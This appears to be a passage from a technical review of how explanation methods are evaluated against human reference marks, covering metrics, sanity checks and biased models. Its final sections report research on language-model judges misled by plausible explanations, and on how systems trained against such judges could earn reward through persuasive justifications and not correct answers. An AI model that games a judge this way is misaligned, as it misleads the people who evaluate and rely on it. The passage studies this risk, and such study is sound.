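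Q's reciprocal rank of 0.50 (last column) is slightly worse than the average for a random order. Three of the ten lines are relevant, so a random order often puts one of them near the top. Reciprocal rank is therefore a weak measure for short functions with several marked lines.

P and Q have the same F1 at every cutoff except two. P has the higher F1 at a cutoff of one line (0.50 against 0), and Q does at four. Reporting only the top four lines would make Q look much better, and reporting only the top three would show no difference.

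Changing the annotator reverses the result. With four lines each, P has an F1 of 0.86 against annotator B's marks (lines 3, 5 and 6) and Q has 0.57, whereas against A's marks these scores are swapped. If A and B had agreed on lines 3, 5, 6 and 7, both explanations would score 0.75.

Calculating the share of weight on A's lines, which is 53% for P, requires the weight of each line, not just the order of the lines. If Q gave 30 points to line 1 and 20 each to lines 6, 3 and 7, its share would be 60%. If it gave 70 points to line 1 and 8 to each of the other three, its share would be 24%.

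### Matching the measure to its use

The form of the explanation and the reference rules out some measures, and the intended use helps to choose among the rest.

| What the user does | Explanation | Reference | Suitable measures | Setting to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a fixed number of parts | Selection, or scores with a cutoff | Marked parts | Precision, recall, F1, IoU | Cutoff |
| Reads until the first relevant part | Ranked parts | Marked parts | Reciprocal rank, initial false alarm | Order of ties |
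| Needs every relevant part | Ranked parts | Marked parts | Average precision, recall at k | Order of ties, k |
| Looks at a whole heatmap | Scores | Marked parts | Share of weight | Negative scores |
| Compares degrees of importance | Scores or ranks | Graded or ranked parts | nDCG, rank correlation | Which parts to include |
| Checks a category | Label | Label | Accuracy, plain average of F1 | Rare categories |
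| Reads a sentence | Text | Text or list of criteria | Claims scored by a language model | Judge and prompt |

Comparing an explainer that only selects lines with one that scores them requires a measure from the first row, which ignores some of the information in the scores.

Two measures can also complement each other. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses both the share of weight and IoU to evaluate explanations of disturbances in electrical signals. The share of weight reflects the size of the scores, while IoU reflects only which parts of the signal are selected.

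For IoU, that paper selects as many time points as the disturbance lasts. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) similarly sets k for images to the number of pixels that experts marked. For the ten-line function, this rule gives k = 3, and P and Q tie. The rule prevents researchers from choosing a flattering cutoff, but it takes the number of selected items from the reference. A developer doesn't know in advance how many lines matter, so the rule is better for comparing explainers than for estimating how much one would help a developer.

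Almost any explanation scores well on the share of weight and IoU when the reference covers nearly the whole input, as it does for electrical disturbances that last the entire recording. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for testing explanations of time series, can adjust the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves for how much of the input is relevant.

### How settings change the leading method

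*Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) examines how such choices affect comparisons of heatmaps. The paper uses "alignment" to mean agreement with any reference, so the term also covers measures from the classification-based and ranking-based families.

They used four datasets and trained one classifier on each. Two datasets were synthetic, one with 1,400 flat images of circles, squares and triangles, and the other with 1,400 three-dimensional volumes containing spheres, cubes and pyramids. The remaining two were a set of 6,000 brain MRI slices and a set of 1,110 chest CT scans.

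A single outline of each object or diseased area was used to make four references: the filled region, its boundary, a box around it and a small marker near its centre. All four come from the same knowledge, so they differ only in how they represent it.

Karagoz and colleagues first examined the shapes of heatmaps produced by 15 attribution methods. Grad-CAM and its variants highlighted compact regions, while others highlighted mainly edges or scattered areas, and some produced different patterns on different datasets. They then compared four contrasting methods: saliency, which uses plain gradients; integrated gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a neutral input to the actual one; Grad-CAM; and Guided Grad-CAM, which adds fine detail to Grad-CAM's regions.

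The rankings used four measures: IoU, the pointing game, the share of weight inside the reference, and the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two shapes are. Each had a hard version that used only the highest-scoring 10% of locations and a soft version that used all the scores. Soft IoU, for example, takes the smaller of the explanation's value and the reference's value at each location, adds these up, and divides by the sum of the larger values.

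A soft measure needs no cutoff, but it may depend on the scale of the scores. Dividing P's scores by 30, so that the highest is 1, gives a soft IoU of 0.39 with A's marks, while dividing them by 100, so that they sum to 1, gives 0.15.

To combine the measures, Karagoz and colleagues standardised each one across the four methods, so 0 is the average of the four and 1.5 is the highest possible value. A high score therefore means that a method did better than the other three, but all four could still agree poorly with the reference.

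For each method, they ranked the four references by the method's standardised scores. They then compared the soft and hard rankings using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs are in the same order. The average tau was 0.67 for the flat shapes, 0.42 for both the volumes and the brain scans, and −0.17 for the chest scans. The top reference changed for one of the four methods on the flat shapes, one on the brain scans, two on the volumes and three on the chest scans.

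These figures show which reference favours a method, but a researcher comparing explainers wants to know which method comes first. The table uses the published averages to show which method has the highest average over the four measures.

| Dataset | Version | Region | Boundary | Box | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | Soft | Integrated gradients | Guided Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients |
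| Flat shapes | Hard | Integrated gradients | Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients |
| Volumes | Soft | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
| Volumes | Hard | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Brain scans | Soft | Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM |
| Brain scans | Hard | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
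| Chest scans | Soft | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
| Chest scans | Hard | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Grad-CAM |

Switching from soft to hard measures changes the leading method in 9 of the 16 combinations of dataset and reference. The leading method changes for every reference on the brain scans, where tau was 0.42, but for only one on the chest scans, where tau was negative. Tau is therefore a poor guide to whether the leading method will change.

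The form of the reference changes which explanation method ranks first in five of the eight rows. The ranking also depends on the dataset and its classifier. Saliency ranks first in seven of the eight chest-scan comparisons but last in every comparison on the flat shapes.

The averages also hide disagreement among the measures. On the flat shapes, with soft measures and a box as the reference, integrated gradients has the best average, but Grad-CAM has a standardised IoU of 1.49, almost the maximum.

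Karagoz and colleagues recalculated the soft rankings on 1,000 random resamples of the images and concluded that sampling did not drive the patterns. That conclusion is less convincing for the chest scans, because only 50 of the test scans had annotations. On those scans, Grad-CAM's average with the box has a 95% interval from −0.88 to −0.13, compared with 0.11 to 0.17 on the flat shapes. Resampling images also can't show whether a newly trained classifier would give the same results.

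They also varied the cutoff for the hard measures from 1% to 100% of the image. The Hausdorff distance changed most, and the pointing game changed least because it depends on the highest point. They call a range of cutoffs stable if the score stays close to its value at 100%. But at 100%, every explanation selects the whole image and gets the same score, so a stable range may only show where the measure no longer distinguishes explanations. For example, P and Q count as stable from the fifth line on, where their F1 scores are identical. Scores at a few cutoffs that a user might realistically choose would be more informative.

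The study recommends matching the measure to the shape of the heatmap, such as using overlap measures for compact regions. This could make comparisons unfair if each method is judged by the measure that suits it best, for example if P is judged by reciprocal rank and Q by F1 with four lines. It is better to choose measures based on the intended use and apply the same ones to every method. The study also recommends reporting both soft and hard versions, which doesn't cause this problem.

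The same kind of reversal occurs with text. *Disagreeing Rationales* trained two versions of a hate speech classifier, one on the words that most annotators had marked and one on the words that any annotator had marked. It used the classifiers' attention weights as explanations.

| Training words, English posts | IoU-based F1 | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by most annotators | 0.14 | 0.75 |
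| Marked by any annotator | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The first measure requires a cutoff and counts explanations that overlap enough with the marked words. The second uses the order of all the words. On a Portuguese dataset, both measures favoured the first version. Annotators agreed more closely on that dataset (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.62, compared with 0.49 for English), which may be why the two measures agreed there. Training used one fixed random seed, so chance may also have contributed to the reversal.

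### Whether a measure is reliable

A measure is useful for choosing an explainer only if it ranks explainers similarly on different inputs. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, tested this by ranking the explainers on each image and computing Krippendorff's alpha with the images as raters. Alpha is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are random.

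Alpha can be low even when most inputs agree. For example, average precision ranked method P first on five of the six functions and method Q first on one, which gives an alpha of 0.39.

Fresz and colleagues arranged four photographs in a square, two of the class to be explained and two of other classes, and checked whether an explanation put its weight on the two from the class to be explained. They assume that the classifier can tell the classes apart and that its evidence for a class comes mainly from pictures of that class. Under these assumptions, the measures assess correctness and contrastivity (how well an explanation sets one output apart from others). They did not measure coherence, but the reliability test would work equally well for it.

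The table gives alpha for precision, the share of positive weight on the right photographs, across eight explanation methods.

| Photographs | ResNet50 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 varied classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Two similar breeds of mountain dog | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The same measure was reliable for one classifier on easy images and nearly useless for another on hard ones, so a reliability figure from one study may not hold for another model or dataset. The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of explanation methods. LIME had the best average precision with ResNet50 but the fifth best with VGG11.

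A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. Ranking the methods alphabetically, for example, would have an alpha of 1. Recall here is the share of the weight on the right photographs that is positive. For the mountain dogs and ResNet50, it had an alpha of 0.98 across the four methods that also give negative scores, while precision had 0.24. One of these methods, B-cos, gives hardly any negative scores, so its recall is high wherever it puts its weight. The near-perfect alpha for recall may largely reflect tendencies like this.

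Fresz and colleagues found that different measures usually ranked methods differently and that no method did well on every measure. Scores also varied widely between images, sometimes from 0 to 1. They note that an explanation of a single well-placed pixel would get a perfect score but tell the user almost nothing.

### What to decide before seeing the results

The settings in *Unpacking the Evaluators* include four references and four measures, each measure with a soft version and ten hard ones, so one method can have up to 176 scores on one dataset. Many of these scores are closely related, but researchers still have a lot of room to choose a favourable one afterwards.

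To prevent this, the researcher can write down in advance one main measure, its cutoff, the reference and the rule for including inputs. The plan should also cover ties, negative scores and inputs without a marked part. For a tool that shows developers four lines, the main measure might be recall at 4, on which Q scores 1 and P scores 0.67. The researcher can still report the other measures as secondary results.

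A researcher who uses other functions to set the cutoff should report doing so. The reporting checklist in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) includes the cutoff, the rule for choosing it and the data used to choose it.

### What to report

Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose a standard form for papers that introduce a measure of explanation quality. They reviewed eleven surveys and found that papers often don't state which property a measure targets or when its results are valid, and rarely discuss disagreements between measures.

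Their card has four sections. The first gives the measure's name, the property it targets, and whether the evidence comes from calculations, user studies or experts in real settings. The second covers the type of model and data and the measure's assumptions. The third covers the available code, the evidence that the measure works, known failures and "gaming risk", meaning ways to score well without improving the property. The fourth compares the measure with others, lists its limitations, and states which property takes priority if the measures disagree. The choice of priority is more credible if the researcher makes it before seeing the results.

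An explainer could game the share of weight by putting all the points on a single marked line. Gipiškis and Kurasova illustrate gaming with a correctness test that deletes the highest-ranked parts of an input. An explainer could do well on it by choosing parts whose removal makes the input look unnatural, which disrupts the model's output.

The card has no separate fields for several details that readers need to interpret a coherence score. A study that uses a coherence measure could add these details.

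| Item | What to report | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and its source | Who made it, from what and for what purpose | Lines 3, 6 and 7, marked by one expert |
| Annotator agreement | The measure of agreement and how much each annotator marked | Kappa of 0.52 between A and B, who each marked 30% of the lines |
| Cutoff | The value and the reason for it | Top three lines, the number a developer would read |
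| Chance baseline | The average random score and the kind of randomness | F1 of 0.30 for three lines drawn separately |
| Spread over inputs | The number of inputs and how much scores vary | Average precision of 0.40 to 0.90 on six functions |

It also helps to report the highest score possible with the chosen settings. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a separate proposal for AI evaluations in general, asks for this maximum. With three marked lines and a cutoff of five, the highest possible F1 is 0.75, which both P and Q reach.

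The report should also include the explanation method's settings. The checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) covers which output the scores explain, how the method divides the input into parts and which random seeds it uses. The seed matters for methods such as LIME, which change the input at random, because a run with a different seed can put the lines in a different order.

To show the spread, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) plots the full range of scores over the images and the range of the middle half. When two methods explain the same inputs, the spread of the differences between their scores on each input is also worth reporting. For methods P and Q, these differences range from −0.03 to 0.23.

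Publishing the raw attribution scores and the reference for every input would let readers calculate all the other measures themselves.

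## Interpreting a high or a low score

Calculating a coherence score doesn't involve the explained model, so a low score can have three causes. The model may rely on different evidence from people, the explanation may be wrong about what the model relies on, or the reference may be wrong, for example because the patch it came from also tidied up nearby code. A high score doesn't rule out any of these problems, because an explanation method may return what people expect regardless of what the model does.

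### A detector that counts lines

Suppose a vulnerability detector flags every function with more than eight lines. It might do fairly well on real code if long functions contain more flaws. When it flags the ten-line function, every line contributes equally to the length, so SHAP divides the influence equally and gives each line 10 points. That explanation is correct, but it puts 30% of the weight on annotator A's lines (3, 6 and 7), which is the chance level.

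Suppose another method ignores the detector and divides the 100 points among the lines that read a message or write to memory. These are lines 3, 6 and 7, so its share is 100%. A developer who trusted this explanation would conclude that the detector had recognised the missing length check, and would have no warning that the detector misses the same flaw in a seven-line function.

If a better detector recognised the missing check, both explanations would keep their scores. The explanation with ten equal scores would still get 30%, but it would no longer describe the detector accurately.

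### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should evaluate an explanation's plausibility, defined as how convincing it is to people, separately from its faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

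Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgments of explanations, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and wouldn't need one. They also exclude human-provided reference labels, because these record what the model should do, while an explanation must also account for the model's mistakes.

Better performance by users also doesn't establish that explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the explanations that look sensible, even though the highlighted words have nothing to do with the system's reasoning. Similarly, the time that programmers saved with CCLink's links is not evidence that the links were faithful.

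Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so it is always possible to find an input where the two differ. They propose measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

### Heatmaps that resemble edge detection

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some heatmaps explaining image classifiers looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. The edges in a photograph of a bird include the bird's outline, so people who expect the classifier to rely on the bird may take such a heatmap as confirmation.

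Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a heatmap depends on the model by replacing the network's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recalculating the heatmap at each step. Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same heatmap throughout. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which builds on guided backpropagation.

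Networks trained on images with shuffled labels memorised those labels and could only guess on new images. Yet guided backpropagation on these networks still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

Methods that fail this check can still lead a coherence ranking. For example, Guided Grad-CAM led the soft rankings on the brain scans in the comparison by Karagoz and colleagues. They used a different classifier from Adebayo and colleagues, so their heatmaps may have depended more on the classifier, but we can't tell from the coherence scores alone.

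#### What later work made of the check

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the randomisation check as a necessary condition for any explanation method. Passing it is much weaker evidence than failing it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the check to a new image classifier and found that randomising the parameters changed its heatmaps considerably. This shows that the heatmaps depend on the parameters. The paper also takes it as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses, but a heatmap can depend on the parameters and still be wrong.

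Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that random heatmaps score very well on the check. A common measure of similarity between two heatmaps depends on how their values vary together, and random values don't. A method that gave the ten lines new random scores on every run would appear very sensitive to the model. The check therefore favours gradient-based methods, which are often noisy.

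They also showed that a faithful explanation should sometimes stay the same after randomisation. If the layers that keep their original parameters ignore part of the input, randomising the other layers doesn't make that part relevant. Some networks also have connections that carry information past a layer, so randomising that layer may barely change the output. The line-counting detector is an extreme case if its network receives only the number of lines, because it still depends only on length after randomisation. The correct explanation would give each line 10 points before and after, and would fail the check.

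Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation check with a deletion test, in which they replaced the highest-scoring regions of images with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation did better than three gradient-based methods on the deletion test but worse on the randomisation check. The researchers recommend using the check only to see whether randomisation changes an explanation at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

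Adebayo and colleagues' results also depended partly on whether they kept the signs of the scores. After they randomised several of the model's layers, the integrated gradients heatmap still showed the bird's outline. Its rank correlation with the original heatmap remained noticeable when they used absolute scores, but fell to zero almost immediately when they used signed scores.

#### Random language models

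More recent work has applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into many features that are each active on only a few inputs. A second language model describes when a feature is active, and the feature's interpretability score measures how well the description identifies those inputs. This score also rewards explanations that make sense to a reader, but it isn't a coherence score because no person supplies a reference.

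Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. In many settings, the trained and randomised models had similar interpretability scores, especially the larger models. The descriptions of the randomised models' features may still be accurate, since many of these features responded to one or a few specific words, a pattern that can survive random processing because it is already in the text. In the trained models, features became less tied to single words in later layers, but the interpretability score didn't capture this difference.

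*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports interpretability scores of 0.87 for restricted baseline autoencoders and 0.90 for fully trained ones. Small differences in the score are therefore poor evidence that training found meaningful features. One of the baselines wasn't entirely random, though, because it had to keep each feature's direction close to a random starting point but could still turn it by up to 37 degrees.

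### Deleting the highlighted input

Jacovi and Goldberg describe two versions of the deletion test. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes without the highest-ranked parts, and sufficiency measures how well those parts alone preserve it.

The line-counting detector shows why the test needs a comparison with random deletion. Deleting the highlighted lines (3, 6 and 7) leaves seven lines, so the flag disappears and the incorrect explanation seems to pass. Deleting any other three lines also removes the flag, so the highlighted lines are no more important than random ones.

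Deleting the lines one at a time gives a different misleading result. Each deletion leaves nine lines, so the flag stays and no line seems to matter, even though deleting any two lines removes the flag. Jacovi and Goldberg call the underlying premise the linearity assumption, meaning that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. They report that many tests rely on this assumption, but they don't endorse it.

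The result also depends on what replaces the deleted part. If the researcher replaces lines 3, 6 and 7 with blank lines and the detector counts blank lines, the flag stays. This is the most informative of these tests, because it suggests that the detector doesn't use the content of those lines. Binder and colleagues note that different replacements give different measurements, and that an altered input may look unlike anything the model normally receives. A change in output may then be a reaction to the strange input. However, deletion tests at least examine the trained model that people will use, unlike randomisation, which replaces it with one that nobody would use.

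### Training on data with a known shortcut

Researchers can also build a case in which they know what the model relies on. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan did this in *Explanation Alignment* with handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They added a coloured 5 × 5 pixel square to the corner of each image. In one version of the dataset, each digit from 0 to 9 had its own colour of square, so a network could learn to read the colour instead of the digit. In the other, the colours were random. They trained one network on each version and used plain gradients to explain the predictions.

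| Network trained on | Accuracy, matching colours | Accuracy, random colours | Highest score in the digit | Highest score in the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching colours | 0.996 | 0.461 | 4.8% | 93.7% |
| Random colours | 0.981 | 0.981 | 69.9% | 0% |

Both networks did well on images with matching colours, so ordinary test accuracy did not reveal a problem. Their coherence scores, measured against the digit, were very different. The last two columns are pointing-game scores. The square covers only about 3% of an image, so a random pixel would rarely land in it.

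The drop in accuracy from 0.996 to 0.461 is essential evidence that the network used the colour, because a network trained with a shortcut doesn't necessarily use it. But a network that used only the colour would be right about 10% of the time when the colours are random, so this one must also have used the digit to some extent, and its reasoning isn't completely known.

Comparing an explanation with the square does not break Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against labels from people, because tests show that the network uses the square, and nobody thinks the square is a good way to recognise digits. The main assumption is that an explanation method that finds an obvious planted shortcut will also work on ordinary models, where the evidence may be subtler and more spread out.

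Constructed data can also show that a measure's scores are too high. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features and trained four types of autoencoder on it. In their more realistic setting, where some features were much more common than others, each autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%.

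### What coherence is useful for

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) argue in *EXSUM* that a useful explanation must be easy to understand as well as faithful, and they link ease of understanding to agreement with human expectations. A reader who already expects positive words to count towards a positive review can remember that rule and apply it to new cases. An accurate explanation with no familiar pattern is harder to turn into a general understanding of the model.

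But readers can also generalise too quickly from a familiar pattern. Zhou and colleagues used SHAP to explain a classifier of film reviews, and in one sentence "memorable" scored 0.48. This fits expectations and suggests that even more positive words score between 0.48 and 1, but only 3.1% of them did. To cover 90% of these words, the researchers had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which shows little more than that such words rarely count against a positive review. Readers also tend to expect words such as "for" to score near zero, but more than a third scored outside the range from −0.05 to 0.05.

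In the ExSum framework, readers write down rules that predict the importance scores an explanation gives to words. ExSum then measures how many words each rule covers, how often the rule is right and how precise it is. The last two usually conflict, because a rule that predicts a wider range of scores is right more often but is less precise. Coherence with prior knowledge can make a rule easier to think of, but only a test on many inputs can show whether the rule is right.

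#### Finding a biased model

A mismatch with expectations can also reveal a problem in the model. Bang and colleagues trained two networks on photographs from the CelebA dataset to tell whether a person was smiling. One network's training images paired smiling with black hair and not smiling with blond hair at a ratio of 100 to 1. The other network's images were balanced.

On test images with a weaker version of the same bias, the biased network classified 93.6% correctly and the other network 91.8%. The researchers used Grad-CAM to explain the predictions and the mouth as the reference. The highest-scoring pixel was in the mouth in none of the images for the biased network and in 26.3% for the other. On balanced test images, the biased network's accuracy fell to 66.2%. The coherence score was an early sign of this problem, and computing it did not require anyone to suspect hair colour first.

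The warning doesn't identify the cause, though. Bang and colleagues trained three more networks on the balanced images and compared the networks' heatmaps with several parts of the face.

| Network | Accuracy | Highest score in the mouth | In the nose | In the hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 92% | 0.2% | 54.3% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 93% | 39.0% | 29.8% | 0.2% |

Network 2 looks almost as bad as the biased network when the reference is only the mouth, even though it learned from balanced images and almost never relied most on hair. That reference was too narrow, because a smile also changes the rest of the face. But when the reference was widened to all of the facial skin, all three networks scored above 99%, so the score no longer distinguished them.

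The explanation method can also lower a score. Bang and colleagues tested 195 networks that classify everyday objects and found that transformers scored lower than convolutional networks. They attribute this partly to plain gradients, which often highlight rectangular patches in transformers. Across these networks, the overlap with the reference ranged from 0 to 0.2 with gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. Researchers looking for biased models should therefore use the same explanation method for every model and preferably compare models of the same type.

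Some networks with high coherence still had low accuracy, perhaps because a model can base its prediction on the right object but use that information poorly, for example by recognising apples only by their colour. Coherence was also unrelated to how well the networks learned a new image dataset from one example per class.

### Judges misled by plausible explanations

If a convincing explanation makes people or models less critical, coherence can do harm even when nobody measures it. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on models that evaluate answers to questions about images. Developers use such judges to train and evaluate other systems, much as Havaldar and colleagues used GPT-4o to score explanations.

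The main test had 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to mislead models. GPT-5.4 mini answered each one, and 96 of its answers were wrong. Fourteen judges saw the image, the question and GPT-5.4 mini's answer, but not the correct answer. They rated each answer as definitely correct, probably correct, probably incorrect or definitely incorrect.

Cai and colleagues varied only the explanation given with the answer. The judges saw no explanation, a plain justification, the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had produced with the answer, or an argument using one of 41 persuasion techniques. These arguments all supported the answer, right or wrong.

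| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

When the judges saw an explanation, the share of wrong answers they rejected fell by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. A plain justification had about the same effect as deliberate persuasion. The judges also accepted more of the correct answers, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from an already poor 58.3%. Someone who looked only at accuracy would probably miss that the judges had become worse at rejecting wrong answers.

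To find out whether the judges had become worse at telling right from wrong or merely more lenient, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(correct answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(correct answers rejected)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means that judges accept answers more readily. For the average rates in the table, a plain justification changes d′ only from 0.54 to 0.61, while c falls from −0.46 to −0.84. Averaging over individual judges also gives a clear fall in c and no clear change in d′, so the explanations mainly made the judges more lenient.

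Two controls suggest that the content of an explanation mattered. Generic text that looked like an explanation made the judges slightly stricter, and reasoning taken from another question made them much stricter. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called definitely incorrect when those answers came with a plausible explanation, and 10% when the explanation was generic.

When shown explanations, the eight open-source judges rejected wrong answers about 20 points less often. Four of the six proprietary judges rejected wrong answers 4 to 13 points less often, but the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected them more often. The open-source models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the average may overstate the effect on stronger judges.

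Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the effect. On 70 easy questions, the judges answered 93.2% correctly themselves, yet persuasive explanations still reduced their rejection of deliberately wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question before judging, helped on average, but results varied widely. The conservative instruction raised one judge's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by one point.

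The study shows a risk of treating a coherent explanation as evidence that an answer is right. A judge with access to the image can check an explanation's claims, but the judges in this study often accepted answers that the image contradicted. The study doesn't show that coherence measures are inaccurate, because the judges assessed answers and did not score explanations for coherence.

### Training systems to raise the score

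Once researchers can calculate a coherence score, they can train a system to increase it. Nauta and colleagues consider using quality measures during training the most promising direction for the field, and Bang and colleagues propose using a measure of agreement with human explanations in this way. The consequences depend on whether training changes the explanation method or the model being explained.

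An explanation method trained to reproduce experts' marks on thousands of functions could learn to highlight lines 3, 6 and 7 of the example, but the detector would still count lines. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that training programs to write explanations from human examples encourages plausibility but doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Explanations tuned to a score may not even look reasonable, as shown by the heatmaps that Kazmierczak and colleagues tuned to their automatic score.

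Training the explanation method also removes the warning that coherence scores can give. A method that had learned to highlight the mouth in every photograph would have done so for the biased smile detector too, and nobody would have noticed the problem with hair. Nauta and colleagues cite the view that optimising an explanation to hide undesirable attributes is unethical. A developer could unintentionally hide them by selecting the method with the highest coherence.

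Training the explained model has a better rationale, because it could change the evidence that the model uses. The usual approach adds a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = prediction error + λ × share of weight outside the reference

λ determines how much accuracy to give up for coherence. For the smile detector, the penalty would discourage reliance on hair. It would also discourage reliance on the cheeks and eyes if the reference contained only the mouth, so an error in the reference would become part of the model.

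Training can also reduce the penalty without changing the model's reasoning in the intended way. Jacovi and Goldberg describe experiments in which researchers trained models to imitate another model's predictions while giving different explanations. The experiments show that training can alter an explanation while leaving the predictions almost unchanged. They used attention weights as explanations, however, and other methods may be harder to manipulate.

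Training with a judge creates a similar incentive. If a judge accepts more wrong answers when they come with plausible explanations, a system trained on its verdicts can earn rewards by writing better justifications instead of finding better answers. Cai and colleagues measured the judges' verdicts but did not train a system on them, so it is unknown how strong this effect would be.

A researcher who trains for coherence therefore needs evidence that the training changed how the network makes its predictions, and not only the coherence score. For the smile detector, accuracy on balanced photographs would be a good test. If the penalty raised the share of weight on the mouth but accuracy on those photographs stayed at 66%, the network would probably still be using hair colour.
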